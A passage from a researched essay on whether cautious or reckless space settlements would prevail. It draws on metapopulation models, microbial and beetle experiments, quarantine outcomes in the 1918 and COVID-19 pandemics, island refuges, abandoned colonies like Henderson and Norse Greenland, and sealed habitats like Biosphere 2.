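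Selection against reckless settlements also requires many deaths. If both types have a founding rate of 0.10 and the 100 sites start with 35 settlements of each, halving the ratio of reckless to cautious settlements takes about twenty disasters, each of which kills everyone in the settlement that caused it.

Selection can stall before it eliminates reckless settlements if some settlements switch between reckless and cautious. If 1 percent of settlements switch each decade, in either direction, selection stalls with 19 percent still reckless. If 2 percent switch, it stalls at 29 percent. These are very modest rates of political change, so the assumption that caution is inherited may be the weakest part of the argument for selection.

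Learning could work much faster, since one disaster might frighten people in every settlement that hears of it. But only settlements in contact with the others would hear of it.

### Rescue and contagion

In the site model, contact between settlements only does harm, by allowing disasters to spread. Ecologists usually think of contact as a benefit. *When Local Extinction and Colonization of River Fishes Can Be Predicted* describes the "rescue effect", in which a strong flow of immigrants keeps a small population from dying out. A shipment of medicine or a few hundred new colonists could do the same for a settlement.

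*Disease in Metapopulation Models* (Hess, 1996) modeled both the benefit and the danger of animals moving between populations. Conservationists were building wildlife corridors to allow this movement, and most models of divided populations supported them, but epidemic models suggested that the corridors would spread disease. Hess found that a highly contagious disease of moderate severity could spread widely and make it more likely that all the populations would die out.

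Severity matters because a disease that kills too quickly leaves no one to carry it. The worst diseases in Hess's simulations left infected populations large enough to send out migrants but barely able to replace their own numbers, so they died out by chance. By this reasoning, a virus that killed everyone on a moon of Jupiter within a month would be fairly safe for neighbouring settlements, and an illness with a two-year incubation period would be much more dangerous.

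*Infectious disease in animal metapopulations* (Park, 2012) gives rates that show how the two effects combine. Healthy populations die out at rate 1 and infected ones at rate 2, and an infected migrant who reaches a healthy population infects it half the time. The equations have a simple solution if the disease travels only with migrants, as in Hess's model. As the movement rate rises to 3, the occupied share of sites climbs to 67 percent. Above that rate the disease takes hold, and the occupied share falls to 50 percent at a movement rate of 4. It returns to 67 percent only at a rate of 6, when populations refound each other fast enough to make up for the losses to disease. A moderate amount of contact can therefore be worse than less or more.

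Park also looked at pathogens that survive in the environment and at infections from another species. When either was the only source of disease, more movement always increased the number of occupied sites. Isolation gives no protection against a threat that doesn't depend on movement between settlements, such as a design fault they all share, and it removes the chance of rescue.

Some ecologists think Hess overstated the danger of contact. *Disease, habitat fragmentation and conservation* (2002) objects that infected populations in Hess's models die out rather than recover with resistance. When the paper allows for resistance, or for a second host species that carries the disease, the benefits of corridors far outweigh the risks. Which result applies to settlements depends on the disaster. A community that survives an epidemic may be immune to the next outbreak and able to help its neighbours,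 so contact seems beneficial for moderate disasters. Hess's assumption is right for a disaster that leaves no survivors.

The pattern of connections matters too. Hess compared populations connected in a chain, in a ring, as spokes around a hub, and with every population linked to every other. Quarantining a central population made extinction much less likely in the chain and the hub, but a single quarantine helped little where migrants could move directly between any two populations. A space station that inspects ships might therefore protect a group of settlements if every ship has to stop there.

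Hubs have a drawback, which appears in *When environmentally persistent pathogens transform good habitat into ecological traps* (Leach, Webb and Cross, 2016). The paper simulates diseases spreading through 100 patches of varying quality. For diseases with an intermediate ability to spread, landscapes of good habitat supported fewer animals in total than landscapes of poor habitat. The best patches attracted migrants, rarely stood empty and stayed infected, so they kept passing the disease on. The richest settlement could do the same, because everyone wants to trade with it. These results all come from models, but biologists have also run experiments on how migration affects divided populations.

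### Frontiers select for speed

Some astronomers have predicted that selection would favour prudent alien civilisations. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes Carl Sagan and William Newman, who argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations do not survive long once they have apocalyptic weapons. Those that survive long enough to colonise much of the galaxy would therefore be the least aggressive. Michael Papagiannis expected limits to growth to have the same effect, leaving a galaxy of "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

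The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection on a frontier would favour speed. In his model, colonists send out "seeds", which could be as small as a grain of pollen or as large as a battleship. The first seed to reach an unoccupied star system, or "oasis", takes it, builds up an economy there and sends out seeds of its own.

If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives the journey, it has on average G = N/A surviving daughter colonies. When G is above 1 at the front of the wave, colonists there can give up some growth for speed, by launching earlier with fewer seeds or by sending them farther. Those who do so pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G equals 1, when on average only one of a colony's seeds succeeds and any further gain in speed would make the line die out. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain.

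The site model gives a milder version of the same result. Self-destruction slows the growth of reckless settlements, but nearly every site on a frontier is empty, so they still grow faster than cautious ones. In the illustration, the rates are 15 percent per decade for reckless settlements and 9 percent for cautious ones.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that frontier colonists would tolerate local risks, because these average out across a wide front, but might be less tolerant of correlated ones. A gamble that could wipe out a whole region is bad for the lineage that takes it. However, the colonists would neglect whatever happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Destroying a colony after that point doesn't slow its descendants' expansion, so selection on the frontier can't remove disasters that come late.

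Most of the settled volume would eventually lie far behind the front, where the argument for speed is weaker. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with fewer resources than an invasion would take, although destroying it might take few. What lives in a region long after the wave has passed would then depend mainly on which of the first colonists left someone behind. He allows that local selection might eventually favour certain kinds of stay-behind colonist, but doesn't work out which. The site model suggests that this depends on spill. Without spill, one cautious settlement among 74 reckless ones would reduce the reckless to a single settlement in about 4,400 years, which is very short on Hanson's timescale of a million years. With a spill above the threshold, the reckless would keep what they had reached first. The cautious could also take over only where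 some of them were present, and the racers might already have taken the region's best resources.

How far this applies to real colonisation is uncertain. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone, and he sees at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit 5 percent or more of our descendants. *Space races* objects that he assumes colonists advance in short hops, so that selection acts over many generations. If seeds could cross very long distances in one flight, there would be few generations, and the strategies of the first colonists might survive.

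It is also unclear whether speed requires recklessness. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption", an idea associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*). It holds that people with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals and then use the resources they win for better ends. If cautious settlements in the illustration could copy the reckless founding rate of 0.20 without the extra accidents, they would grow by 19 percent per decade on an empty frontier, compared with 15 percent for reckless settlements, and would win everywhere at any level of spill.

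Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. His main example is "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner, and no one who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else would copy them. He also suggests that less reflective or cautious agents might have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A commenter gave the example of a race to launch probes, in which anyone who stops to think first is at a disadvantage. If reckless settlements are fast because they skip tests and quarantines, cautious ones can't match their speed without taking on the same risk of accidents.

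Carlsmith thinks it matters why the competitors race. If they would all prefer to go slower, they can in principle agree to do so, and rules against racing for resources would leave them all better off. Locusts would refuse, because they want to burn resources. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least with locusts. He finds this frightening, since the power to prevent bad competitors from arising could also produce tyranny or stagnation. Another commenter guessed that there was about an 80 percent chance that conditions in space are defence-dominant, and thought unrestrained competition with locusts might therefore lose only about 20 percent of the future's value, but made an exception for vacuum decay.

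### One culture or one AI everywhere

Restraining competition would also weaken selection for prudence. Hanson says an evolutionary analysis needs sufficient variety among colonists, stability from one generation to the next, and number of generations. He imagines a central government that gives all colonists nearly the same "standard personality" for a million years and has each of them suppress deviation in its neighbours and descendants. If colonists with that personality wanted slow colonisation, it would be slow, and no faster type could take over.

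But a more careful type couldn't take over either, because a single global culture has little variation for selection to act on. If all the settlements share one mistaken belief about which experiments are safe, some will be destroyed by it, and settlements with the same belief will refill their sites. Carlsmith mentions people who fear a uniform, badly adapted world culture, and he thinks their fear has some merit. Such a culture could still learn from its disasters, but if it didn't, there would be no rival culture to replace it.

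Hanson thinks a government would have to start early to impose such uniformity. While the region around Earth is still growing and innovating, it can send later, more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once that growth slows, colonists moving away at high speed are effectively out of reach, and if they differ enough from one another, competition begins.

Copies of a single AI could produce the same uniformity without a government. If one AI founded every settlement, all of them would start with the same degree of caution, and the outcome for all hundred would depend on that AI. In the illustration, they would fill 90 sites if the AI was cautious. If it was reckless, they would fill 75 and have three disasters per decade, with no cautious settlements to replace them. If the AIs were designed independently, some would probably be careful, and selection could act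 on the differences between them.

But a careful original would have a large advantage over a mixed population. Its copies would have little reason to race each other, so the hastiest would not gain an advantage at the frontier. They could also copy their values to each new settlement far more exactly than parents can pass theirs on to children, which would prevent the stall that occurs when settlements change their minds.

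Copies of an AI might not stay identical, though, because copies in different places will have different experiences and may come to judge risks differently. Selection can act on these differences only if new settlements inherit them. If each settlement founds others with a copy of its current AI, they inherit its caution or carelessness. If every new settlement starts from the original files, those differences are not passed on, and neither is anything a settlement learned from a near miss. A settlement could report the near miss so that others could correct the original files, but a channel that can change the AI in every settlement can also spread a fault to all of them.

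## Laboratory and field experiments on divided populations

Biologists have tested parts of these models on viruses, bacteria, insects and seaweed. In most experiments, they kept many small populations of one organism, changed the connections between them, and recorded how the populations spread, survived or evolved.

### Restraint in viruses and bacteria

In 2006 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with T4, a virus that multiplies inside the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and then bursts it. They grew the two together in a large network of small wells and regularly moved some of the contents, either only between neighbouring wells or between any wells in the network. The viruses evolved to exploit the bacteria less aggressively when they could move only to neighbouring wells than when they could move to any well.

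A virus that gets into a bacterium and out again quickly beats a slower one in the same well, but it wipes out the bacteria sooner and so produces fewer viruses in total. Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues (2010), in *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, traced this behaviour to a single gene. Mutations in that gene are enough to make the virus T4 both a better competitor and less productive, and the mutants were more common when viruses could migrate anywhere.

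*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review, gives the usual explanation. A virulent parasite soon uses up the healthy hosts around it. If it can move only next door, most of the hosts it finds are already infected, and it may die out before it reaches healthy ones. If it can move anywhere, it keeps reaching healthy hosts. A reckless settlement would have the same advantage if it could found distant daughter settlements before a catastrophe destroyed it. The virus experiments are therefore more relevant to reckless settlements overrunning the rest than to spill.

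Kerr's student Joshua Nahum looked for restraint in bacteria in *Enhancing Evolution* (2013). He used three strains of *E. coli*, one that makes two poisons, one that is vulnerable to them and one that resists them. As in rock-paper-scissors, each strain beats one of the others. The vulnerable strain outgrows the resistant one, the resistant strain outgrows the poisoner, and the poisoner kills the vulnerable strain. Every 12 hours Nahum moved the bacteria into fresh food and let some of them migrate between wells. There were 192 wells, according to Infection Control Today.

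He ran three treatments five times each: all three strains with local migration, all three with migration to any well, and the resistant strain alone with local migration. He then made the resistant bacteria from each run compete with their ancestor. The bacteria from the runs with all three strains and local migration were the weakest competitors, presumably because they grew more slowly.

Slow growth can be an advantage for the resistant strain because a fast-growing resistant patch soon displaces the neighboring poison-producing strain, which had been holding back the vulnerable strain. The vulnerable strain then overruns the resistant patch. When the resistant strain lived alone, fast growth carried no such penalty, and slower growth did not evolve even though migration was local.

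Nahum checked this in computer simulations. He gave one resistant population the same scattered layout but removed the link between fast growth and the death of a patch. Growth rates stayed fairly low at first, because useful mutations spread slowly between patches. In longer runs, growth rates rose to the level he got by shuffling the patches at random.

Even a little contact may change how populations evolve. *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites* describes bacteria and viruses that evolved together at various rates of migration. The viruses could infect more of the bacteria when there was migration, but this advantage levelled off at a rate of about 1 percent, and the rate made no detectable difference among populations with any migration. This is a reason not to assume that a settlement is isolated just because ships rarely visit it, although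 the ability to infect more bacteria is not the same as recklessness.

Simple laboratory systems may also make selection look more dependable than it is. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) followed a virus among the many microbes that live in compost. In closed containers, the virus caused massive outbreaks for 40 weeks without any detectable evolution. When the researchers allowed migration between communities, new variants appeared, spread between containers and replaced the old ones. So heavy losses don't guarantee that selection will change anything. Migration supplied variation for selection to act on, but it also made the communities more alike.

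### Networks that limit a disturbance

Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues (2014), in *Networks on the workbench*, measured how far a local loss spreads. They kept hundreds of springtails, tiny soil animals, in a network of containers joined by passages. The network had modules, which are groups of containers with many links to each other and few to other groups. The team removed most of the animals from one container and tracked the rest with image-recognition software. Among containers the same number of steps from the disturbance, those in the disturbed module had fewer animals than those in other modules.

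The team's reports differ on whether the modules that provide this protection also reduce the total number of animals. In 2014 the researchers saw no sign that they did. In the mathematical model from the final study, published in *Science* in 2017, undisturbed networks held fewer animals when they were more modular. But even a small local disturbance was enough to offset this, because modules shielded most of the containers from the disturbance.

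Removing animals from a container is a mild disaster because nothing harmful moves through the passages. Populations in neighbouring containers presumably suffer because fewer migrants arrive from the emptied one, much as a settlement would suffer from losing a trading partner. The harm from a virus or a self-replicating machine might not weaken in the same way with each step from its source.

*Modularity buffers the spread of spatial perturbations in macroalgal networks* (Mintrone, Rindi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that case, with a field experiment on a living invader, algal turf, which can take over rocky shore where larger seaweed has gone. According to fmread's summary of the study, the researchers set up three networks on the Italian island of Capraia, each with three modules of five small plots and corridors of seaweed between the plots. In 2018 they cleared four of the five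 plots in the middle module of each network. Turf covered about 70 percent of the cleared plots within a few years, then spread along the corridors, mainly into the untouched plot of the same module.

This supports the springtail result, but each disturbed module had only one untouched plot, making three in the whole experiment. Protection also did not increase significantly with distance from the cleared plots, although models had predicted that it would. The summary attributes this discrepancy to waves and other outside disturbances at the edges of the networks.

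*Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior*, another springtail study, kept the containers in place and rewired none, a fifth or all of the links between them. A measure of the whole network's connectivity predicted how the animals spread. The spread of a disease would probably depend on routes in the same way, so two distant habitats with a weekly shuttle between them could infect each other more easily than two close ones that never exchange visitors.

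Cutting links between populations has a drawback when the disaster comes from outside. In *Corridor quality buffers extinction under extreme droughts in experimental metapopulations*, Li (2023) found that good corridors helped springtail populations survive simulated droughts. Closing the corridors would not have kept out the drought, but it would have stopped springtails from moving in to replenish declining populations.

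### Expanding populations

Hanson's argument that frontiers select for speed has a close parallel in beetles. If some beetles are more inclined to travel than others, those beetles collect at the front of an expanding population, breed with each other and pass on the tendency. Biologists call this spatial sorting. Two teams tested its effect by comparing ordinary expansions with ones in which they prevented it. In each generation of these "shuffled" expansions, they counted the beetles in every container, mixed them and randomly returned the original number to each container. This left the front in the same place but filled it with randomly chosen beetles instead of those that had travelled furthest.

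*Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) used flour beetles in rows of small boxes connected by 2-millimetre holes. *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable* (Ochocki and Miller, 2017) used bean beetles in rows of 144 dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas.

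| | Flour beetles (Weiss-Lehman and colleagues) | Bean beetles (Ochocki and Miller) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and shuffled expansions | 28 and 29 | 9 and 9 |
| Beetles at the start of each | 20 | 50 |
| Generations | 8 | 10 |
| Effect of sorting on the average expansion | 6% faster | 8.9% farther |
| Effect on variance between expansions | almost doubled | 41 times as large |
| Effect on reproduction at the front | growth rate 9.9% lower | none found |

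The gain in speed was modest, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 11.6 percent for flour beetles. Behaviour changed more. In sparse populations, descendants of flour beetles from the front dispersed 92 percent more than descendants of beetles from the starting box. Deliberate breeding can change dispersal even faster. In *Genetic architecture of dispersal behaviour in the post-harvest pest and model organism*, selection produced extreme differences between flour-beetle lines in two generations, mostly by making the low-dispersal lines move less.

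The beetle populations that dispersed most were not the ones that grew most slowly, so a trade of growth for speed, as in Hanson's model, does not seem to explain the slower growth at the front. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues suggest "gene surfing" instead. Only a few beetles start each new population at the front, so a harmful gene that one of them happens to carry can become common there and travel onwards. Beliefs could spread in a similar way. If the dozen people who found the first settlement in a region think quarantine is pointless, all its daughter settlements may inherit that view, even though it never gave anyone an advantage.

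Chance also made individual expansions hard to predict. Most of the ordinary bean-beetle expansions went faster than most of the shuffled ones, but the two slowest of the eighteen were ordinary expansions. Humanity may get only one expansion into space, and a small average tendency towards speed is a poor basis for predicting a single case. Ochocki and Miller mention an experiment with the opposite result, in which evolution made expansions of asexual plants more alike. They think this happened because, without genetic mixing, the fastest line takes over the front intact. AI systems that spread by exact copying might behave more like those plants than like beetles.

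The best-known case outside the laboratory is the cane toad, which was released in Queensland in 1935 and has since spread across northern Australia. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)* tracked wild toads and found that dispersal rates rose during the invasion. The toads appear to have started changing shelters more often before they evolved to travel farther each day. But nobody can repeat the invasion with toads shuffled between locations as a control, so it is hard to rule out that something other than evolution made it speed up.

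Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, found that range expansion led a single-celled organism to disperse more. They think it also led to less greedy, or "prudent", foraging at the edge, because individuals that are better at moving are worse at feeding. As a result, populations were denser at the edge than in the core, the reverse of what existing theory predicted.

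Viruses are a better guide to recklessness than beetles are. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* describes an earlier experiment with lambda, a virus that can either kill a bacterium or lie dormant inside it. Early in an epidemic, when uninfected bacteria were plentiful, selection favoured the more virulent strains. As the infection spread, selection began to favour dormant ones. The bacteria were well mixed, so a shortage of new hosts was enough to cause the shift without any barriers. In the site model, reckless settlements similarly gain ground while most sites are empty and lose it as the sites fill up.

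### What carries over to settlements

Nahum found that restraint evolves when fast growers suffer the consequences before they can spread. This is the most useful finding for settlements. It does not depend on genes, so it could apply to laws or customs if daughter settlements inherit them.

None of these experiments included a reckless type that could destroy every population at once. A rapacious virus destroys the population in its own well and perhaps in some others, so the results can't show whether selection would work fast enough when one accident in a thousand kills everybody.

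The laboratory populations also lived in nearly identical conditions, whereas conditions would vary between settlements. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence*, a theoretical study, concludes that differences between populations in how much their members move, how fast they breed, how many the habitat can support and how long immunity lasts always favour more virulent pathogens. If differences between settlements likewise favour reckless ones, experiments with identical wells make restraint look easier to achieve than it would be.

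Unlike bacteria, people can also foresee disasters and copy each other. Copying can spread caution after an accident, but it can just as quickly spread a dangerous shortcut that has made one settlement rich and hasn't killed anyone yet. Reckless settlements could use foresight to avoid the penalty that Nahum's fast-growing bacteria suffered, by founding daughter settlements before trying a risky experiment.

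With only a few settlements, luck would matter much more than it does among millions of bacteria. Suppose there are five cautious and five reckless settlements, with the site model's risks of 1 and 5 percent per decade. There is a one in six chance that a cautious settlement dies first, which would leave the reckless ones in the majority.

The bean beetles went through ten generations in about ten months, but ten generations of cautious settlements in the site model would take at least a thousand years. New technologies would keep changing which habits were dangerous over that time, whereas Nahum's bacteria faced the same two poisons throughout.

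## Isolated communities and closed habitats

No disaster has yet shown whether distance between planets can protect people, but the sea has kept several disasters from spreading. Some communities that lost contact with everyone else died out. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, list both isolation and self-sufficiency among the qualities a refuge needs. The two are hard to combine because few communities make everything they use, and the others need visitors to bring what they lack.

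### Influenza in the Pacific

In November 1918 a steamer from Auckland brought pandemic influenza to Western Samoa, which New Zealand then governed. About a fifth of the population died. American Samoa is in the same archipelago, less than 100 kilometres away by sea. From 23 November its governor made everyone on arriving ships wait five days before landing, and influenza did not reach the territory while the quarantine lasted. When influenza arrived in 1920, the territory recorded no deaths from it among its population of about 8,000.

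The two territories were about equally remote, so distance can't explain the difference. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) covers eleven places in the region and counts a quarantine as strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore. Death rates for Tonga, and a second estimate for Tahiti, come from *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005).

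| Place | Border policy | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | strict quarantine | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict quarantine | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | strict quarantine | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict quarantine, imposed by Australia | under 10 |
| Fiji | partial quarantine | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial quarantine | 190, or about 100 |
| New Zealand | no systematic control | 7.4 |
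| Guam | none | 45 |
| Tonga | none | 42 to 84 |
| Nauru | none | 160 |
| Western Samoa | none | 190 to 220 |

The four places with strict quarantine did well, but quarantine cannot explain all the differences in the table. New Zealand and Western Samoa both let ships in, yet Western Samoa, where food and medical help ran short, had a death rate nearly thirty times as high. McLeod and colleagues add that islands differed in poverty, crowding and earlier exposure to influenza, and that the surviving records are too sparse to separate these causes. It is also unclear why the disease was milder where it arrived late. The virus may have weakened, but there is little evidence for that.

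Fiji and Tahiti failed to keep influenza out because they released passengers who looked well. *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA* describes the same mistake at Cape Nome, Alaska, where officials lifted the quarantine on a steamship's passengers early because nobody had symptoms, and the first death followed. People can pass on influenza a day or two before they feel ill, so a five-day wait catches most cases. A disease with a two-year incubation period would get through any quarantine that a trading settlement could tolerate.

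Closing a port in time also requires warning. *Back to the Future*, a review of the 1918 pandemic, concludes that most countries' ship quarantines failed, either because the virus was already ashore or because infected people without symptoms broke the quarantine. Western Samoa had been infected for about two weeks when American Samoa acted. Australia protected New Caledonia by holding outbound ships for seven days before they sailed. In both cases a settlement survived partly because it was in touch with others, which counts against the idea that safety comes from cutting every link.

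Very few places escaped influenza through remoteness alone. McLeod and colleagues found only one area in the South Pacific, Fiji's Lau and Yasawa islands, with no reported influenza between 1918 and 1922.

### Island states in COVID-19

By 2009 commercial airlines flew to every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* judged timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. This proved too pessimistic, as most Pacific governments closed their borders quickly in 2020, and half of the countries in Oceania kept the strictest level of closure for more than two years.

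Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, in 193 countries during 2020 and 2021. After adjustment for age, islands averaged 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other countries 194.3. Five governments, those of Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it. They averaged −2.1 per 100,000, slightly fewer deaths than expected, against 166.5 for everyone else. China isn't an island, so a government can create a barrier where geography provides none, at least for a while and with a great loss of personal freedom.

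Among islands that banned all arrivals, those that kept the ban longer had fewer excess deaths (a correlation of −0.62). In countries with land borders, the correlation was only −0.13. Poor islands seem to have benefited most. Those with long closures averaged 12.2 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 152.6 for those with short closures. In rich islands, the length of closure made almost no difference.

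Other results make border closure look less important. The nine islands that never banned all arrivals averaged only 27.5, better than either group that did. They included Iceland, Barbados, and Antigua and Barbuda, which all had fewer deaths than expected while using quarantine or screening instead of a total ban. Boyd and colleagues also had a measure of government corruption for 19 islands, and once they took it into account, the length of closure no longer had a statistically significant effect. The sample is small, but competent officials quite likely provided part of the protection that seems to come from being surrounded by water.

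COVID-19 was also a mild test of isolation. It killed a small fraction of those it infected, most islands had weeks of warning, and cargo ships kept sailing. Most island governments could hold out for vaccines from laboratories elsewhere, but the last surviving settlement would have no one left to supply them. Although islands have better odds than that settlement would, *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* advises even well-organised island governments to assume a fairly high chance that they will close the border too late or fail to keep it closed.

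### Which islands could carry on alone

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states on location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, New Zealand a close second and Iceland third, with the rest well behind. The ranking left out how fast each government could close its border. A second version, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14 indicators and some evidence from the early months of COVID-19. The order was the same, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58 out of 1.

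Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson then studied nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Isolation would not protect islands from the soot, because they share the atmosphere with everyone else, but the surrounding ocean would keep them warmer. In the most severe case they considered, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, five island states could still feed their people: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. Whether a nuclear war would produce that much soot is controversial.

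New Zealand's dependence on imports turned out to be a bigger problem than food. The country normally exports far more food than it eats, but its farms depend on imported fuel, and its factories can't make many of the parts that keep power stations, lorries and refrigerators running. Boyd and Wilson describe how these failures could make each other worse until the country settled at roughly the level of eighteenth-century farming. They disagree with Ord, who had written that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't keep most of its technology. They also admit that earlier rankings, including their own, may have given too little weight to trade, so a country near the top of both lists might still lose its industry even if its people survived.

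*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) finds the same difficulty in a wider review of pandemics, nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and the loss of electricity grids. No country is resilient to all of them. Remoteness and a large industrial base both help against most, but remote places seldom have much industry. Japan has the industry and is surrounded by sea, but it relies heavily on trade. Australia does best overall, though even Australia would need trade to continue. The review is not an independent check on the earlier rankings, because Boyd is one of its authors and it partly counts how often the literature mentions each country, which may favour places that researchers have already studied.

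### Colonies that lost contact

Henderson, in the Pitcairn group, is a raised block of limestone with little fresh water. Weisler (1995), in *Henderson Island prehistory*, found evidence that Polynesians lived there for about 600 years and were gone by the seventeenth century. The island could support only a few dozen people. They imported stone blades, pearl shell for fishhooks, oven stones, pigs, seedlings and marriage partners from Mangareva, about 400 kilometres west of the group, according to a University of Queensland summary of Weisler's work (2005). That trade stopped in about 1450. A Spanish expedition found nobody on Henderson in 1606.

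On these dates, the Henderson community could have lasted up to 150 years after its supplies stopped. A visitor in 1500 might have judged it self-sufficient. The National Space Society proposes testing a settlement by cutting off its supplies and seeing if it copes. The test would have to run for generations to detect such a slow decline.

Henderson and Pitcairn are among thirteen "mystery islands" where Europeans found traces of earlier inhabitants but no people. In *No meat on that beautiful shore* (2001), the archaeologist Atholl Anderson attributes the abandonment of the subtropical ones to food shortages rather than the loss of trade. He argues that settlers depleted the seabirds, turtles and shellfish and could not grow enough crops to replace them. In *Between Deterministic and Random Process in Prehistoric Pacific Island Abandonment*, Leppard (2016) objects that Rapa Nui (Easter Island)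 was also small, remote and poor in resources, yet people stayed there.

Leppard combines the explanations. A new colony is small, so its people keep in touch with other islands to find spouses. As the population grows, they can marry at home and the voyages stop. Then the wild food runs out and the population crashes, which leaves the colony as small as it began but without the contacts that once made up for its size. A drought or an epidemic could then wipe it out. Leppard suspects that these islands were too remote to get help but close enough for an occasional canoe to bring disease. This is the human counterpart of Park's model, in which moderate movement between populations was worse than less or more. The evidence is thin, though, because archaeologists can rarely date an abandonment and nobody knows when Eurasian diseases first reached most of the Pacific.

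Norse Greenland was much larger. Its Eastern Settlement, founded in 985, peaked at around 2,000 people, and the Norse had left or died out by about 1450. For decades scholars blamed the cold of the Little Ice Age. UMass Amherst's *Discovering the Story Behind the Viking Disappearance in Greenland* describes research that points instead to drought, which would have ruined the hay that fed the livestock. Harvard Gazette's *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (2023) reports a study in which rising sea level was the likely tipping point, on top of social and economic trouble. Other researchers emphasize the collapse of trade after the Black Death devastated Norway, which had sent the trading ships.

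These causes could have acted together, and a colony that ships visited regularly might have survived any one of them. The ancestors of today's Inuit reached Greenland around the thirteenth century and stayed after the Norse were gone, so the island remained habitable. Norse farmers lacked the skills to live there without hay, iron and timber. A settlement in space would have far fewer alternatives if its original plan failed.

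### Sealed habitats

Unlike an island community, a sealed habitat must maintain its own air. The most ambitious attempt at this was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building of 1.3 hectares in Arizona with its own farm, rainforest and small ocean. Eight people went in on 26 September 1991 and came out two years later. They grew about four-fifths of their food and lost a lot of weight.

Oxygen was the more serious problem. It fell from 21 percent of the air to about 14 percent in sixteen months, roughly what a climber breathes at 4,000 metres, and the crew became exhausted. In January 1993 the managers pumped in oxygen from outside. In 1994 Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues traced the loss to microbes in the rich farm soil, which were using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. A rise in carbon dioxide should have revealed this earlier, but the building's bare concrete was absorbing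 much of the gas.

Biosphere 2 received oxygen from outside and power from generators next door. One crew member left for surgery on an injured finger in the first weeks and came back with supplies. Most of the vertebrate species died out, along with all the pollinating insects. An eight-person settlement on the Moon with the same faults and no outside help would have died.

A second crew of seven entered in March 1994, planning to stay ten months, but left after six. After the owner removed the managers, two members of the first crew, worried about safety, opened the doors and broke the seal. A closed habitat stays isolated only if everyone who can open its doors agrees to keep them shut.

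Later trials have each done better at one part of the problem. In Beijing, eight volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, four at a time, for 370 days in 2017 and 2018. The system recycled about 98 percent of the material they needed, using plants, mealworms and microbes, but its electricity came from outside. NASA kept four people in a mock Mars base in Houston for 378 days, until July 2024, and a second crew began a similar stay in October 2025. These missions test how people cope with confinement and delayed messages, and the crews mostly eat packaged food. In Hawaii, a simulated Mars mission ended after four days in 2018 because a crew member received an electric shock and needed hospital care.

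The longest of these trials lasted two years, whereas Henderson may have taken more than a century to fail. No group has lived in a sealed habitat with its own power, food, air and repairs for even a year, although nothing in the trials suggests that this is impossible. Engineers could avoid the oxygen loss by sealing the concrete and using poorer soil.

### How many people a settlement needs

Published estimates of the smallest workable settlement range from 22 people to 44,000, mostly because researchers disagree about what the settlement has to do.

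| Estimate | Smallest number | What limits it | Help from outside | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguello and colleagues, 2023 | 22 | accidents, stress and clashes of personality | regular supply ships | 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi, 2018 | 98 | inbreeding | none | 6,300 years |
| Salotti, 2020 | 110 | hours of work | none after the initial equipment | open-ended |
| Smith, 2014 | 14,000 to 44,000 | loss of genetic diversity, and room to survive a catastrophe | none | about 150 years |

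Edgar Arguello and colleagues simulated a mining colony on Mars person by person. The settlers had different skills and personalities, and stress or accidents could kill them. The colony counted as stable if it kept at least ten people. Because supply ships kept arriving, the result is an estimate of how many people make a reliable crew and has little bearing on whether a settlement would outlive Earth.

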